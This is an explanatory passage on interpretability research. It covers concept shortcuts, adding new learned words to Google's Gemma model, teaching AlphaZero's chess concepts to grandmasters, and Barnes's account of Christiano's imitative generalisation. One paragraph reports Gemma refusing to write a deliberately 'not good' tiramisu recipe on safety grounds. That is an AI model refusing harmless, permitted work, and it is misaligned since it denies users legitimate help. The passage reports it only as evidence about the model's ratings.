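Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks. In the xor problem, suppose the model also has to predict the logical AND of *c*₁ and *c*₂. Flipping both bits now turns (0, 0) into (1, 1) and changes the second label, so that shortcut no longer works. Three of the 15 shortcuts remain, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same label as each other in both tasks. A third task that depends only on *c*₁ would remove them. Bortolotti and colleagues note that it can be hard to find enough different tasks that share the same concepts.

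Users could also edit the vocabulary by adding, splitting or removing concepts. The experiments on sarcasm and birds are some evidence for this, since adding one concept changed how the model represented the others. But in those experiments, researchers made the edit and already had labels for the new concept. A user who thinks of a new concept has to label examples of it before the model can learn it.

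### New words and new chess ideas

All these remedies try to make the model use concepts that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people also need new words for machine concepts. One of their examples is move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and nobody has identified the general idea behind it. They also argue that familiar words encourage wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a neural network whose activity correlated with the sentiment of a text and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that what the unit detects might differ from what they mean by sentiment.

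Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language may be able to replace a short word for a machine concept, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. A short word is also easy to combine with others, as in "houseboat". They expect machine concepts to become less human once systems surpass people, because those systems will know how to do things that people don't.

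Their method adds a new, initially meaningless word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so that prompts containing the word lead to preferred responses. They tried three words with Google's Gemma model. One was for keeping to a requested length, and responses met the limit much more often with it than with the ordinary word "ensure". Another was for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

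The third word stood for what Gemma itself considers a good response. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for a response that was extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for one that was "extremely not good". When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused, saying that unsafe cooking could cause harm.

The first two words were meant to teach the model human concepts, and only the third was meant to teach people one of the model's. Even that experiment mainly shows that the word affects the output. A user has to read many responses to learn what the word means, and may guess wrong. The refusal is a useful clue that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but people could describe that in ordinary words.

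The better evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the chess program AlphaZero by Lisa Schut and colleagues. Earlier work had found counterparts in AlphaZero of familiar ideas such as king safety. Schut's team looked for ideas that went beyond human knowledge but could still be taught, and successfully taught them to four grandmasters. All four had won world titles, so the result doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the same ideas. Hewitt and colleagues think that choosing such strong players helped, because people learn most easily what lies just beyond their present ability. Chess also makes it relatively easy to test whether someone has learned an idea, since researchers can use AlphaZero to evaluate the moves they choose. There may be no equally good test of whether someone has learned a machine's concept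 of a disease.

### Letting people judge the hypotheses

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains Paul Christiano's proposal for using human judgement in the search for a model. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in a new, unlabelled set stand on grass. A neural network may learn from the labelled set that a husky is a picture with a white lower half. A person would find this absurd and prefer the hypothesis that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, even if both hypotheses fit the labelled photographs equally well.

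Imitative generalisation searches for a set of written instructions *z* that maximises

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum covers the labelled photographs *x* and their labels *y*. Both probabilities are human judgements. The first is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and the second is how likely a person who follows them thinks each label is. Since nobody could make so many judgements, the method trains models to imitate them. People then use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those labels for the rest.

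Suppose people consider the wolf-like description 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, which gives it a lead of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If people give each correct label a probability of 0.90 using the description and 0.95 using the pixel rule, the pixel rule gains about 0.054 per photograph. After 100 photographs it has gained 5.4, and the description is still ahead. After 200 it has gained 10.8, and the pixel rule is ahead. Human judgement therefore protects against an absurd hypothesis only if that judgement is strong enough for the amount of data, or if the absurd hypothesis doesn't fit much better.

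In a comment on the post, the researcher Richard Ngo doubted that people could supply such judgements. He argued that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple claims, which is why they need science, and that *z* might contain thousands of claims that affect one another. Barnes replied that people have no better source of prior judgements than their own, assisted by AI, and that they would only have to compare two versions of *z*, not assign numbers.

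Ngo also asked how the proposal differed from training a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for suspicious explanations. Barnes answered that such explanations might not match the model's actual reasoning. In imitative generalisation, people have to use *z* to make the predictions themselves, so instructions that merely sound good will score badly.

Barnes called the proposal a research idea, not a finished algorithm, partly because searching through long texts was hard. Language models have since made that search more practical, as in the earlier experiment on video game creatures. But nobody in that experiment judged how plausible the written rules were before the system chose among them.

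Written instructions also limit what *z* can express. Barnes doubts that words could convey everything a network has learned about images, let alone about how proteins fold. Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with notes that explain its parts, such as "this unit detects dog ears". People could then use concepts they can't put into words, as long as the notes are true. But a note that called a snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs just as well. Barnes hopes people would reject that note when they saw that the unit didn't respond to ears, tail or fur, but they would need to understand enough of the network to check.
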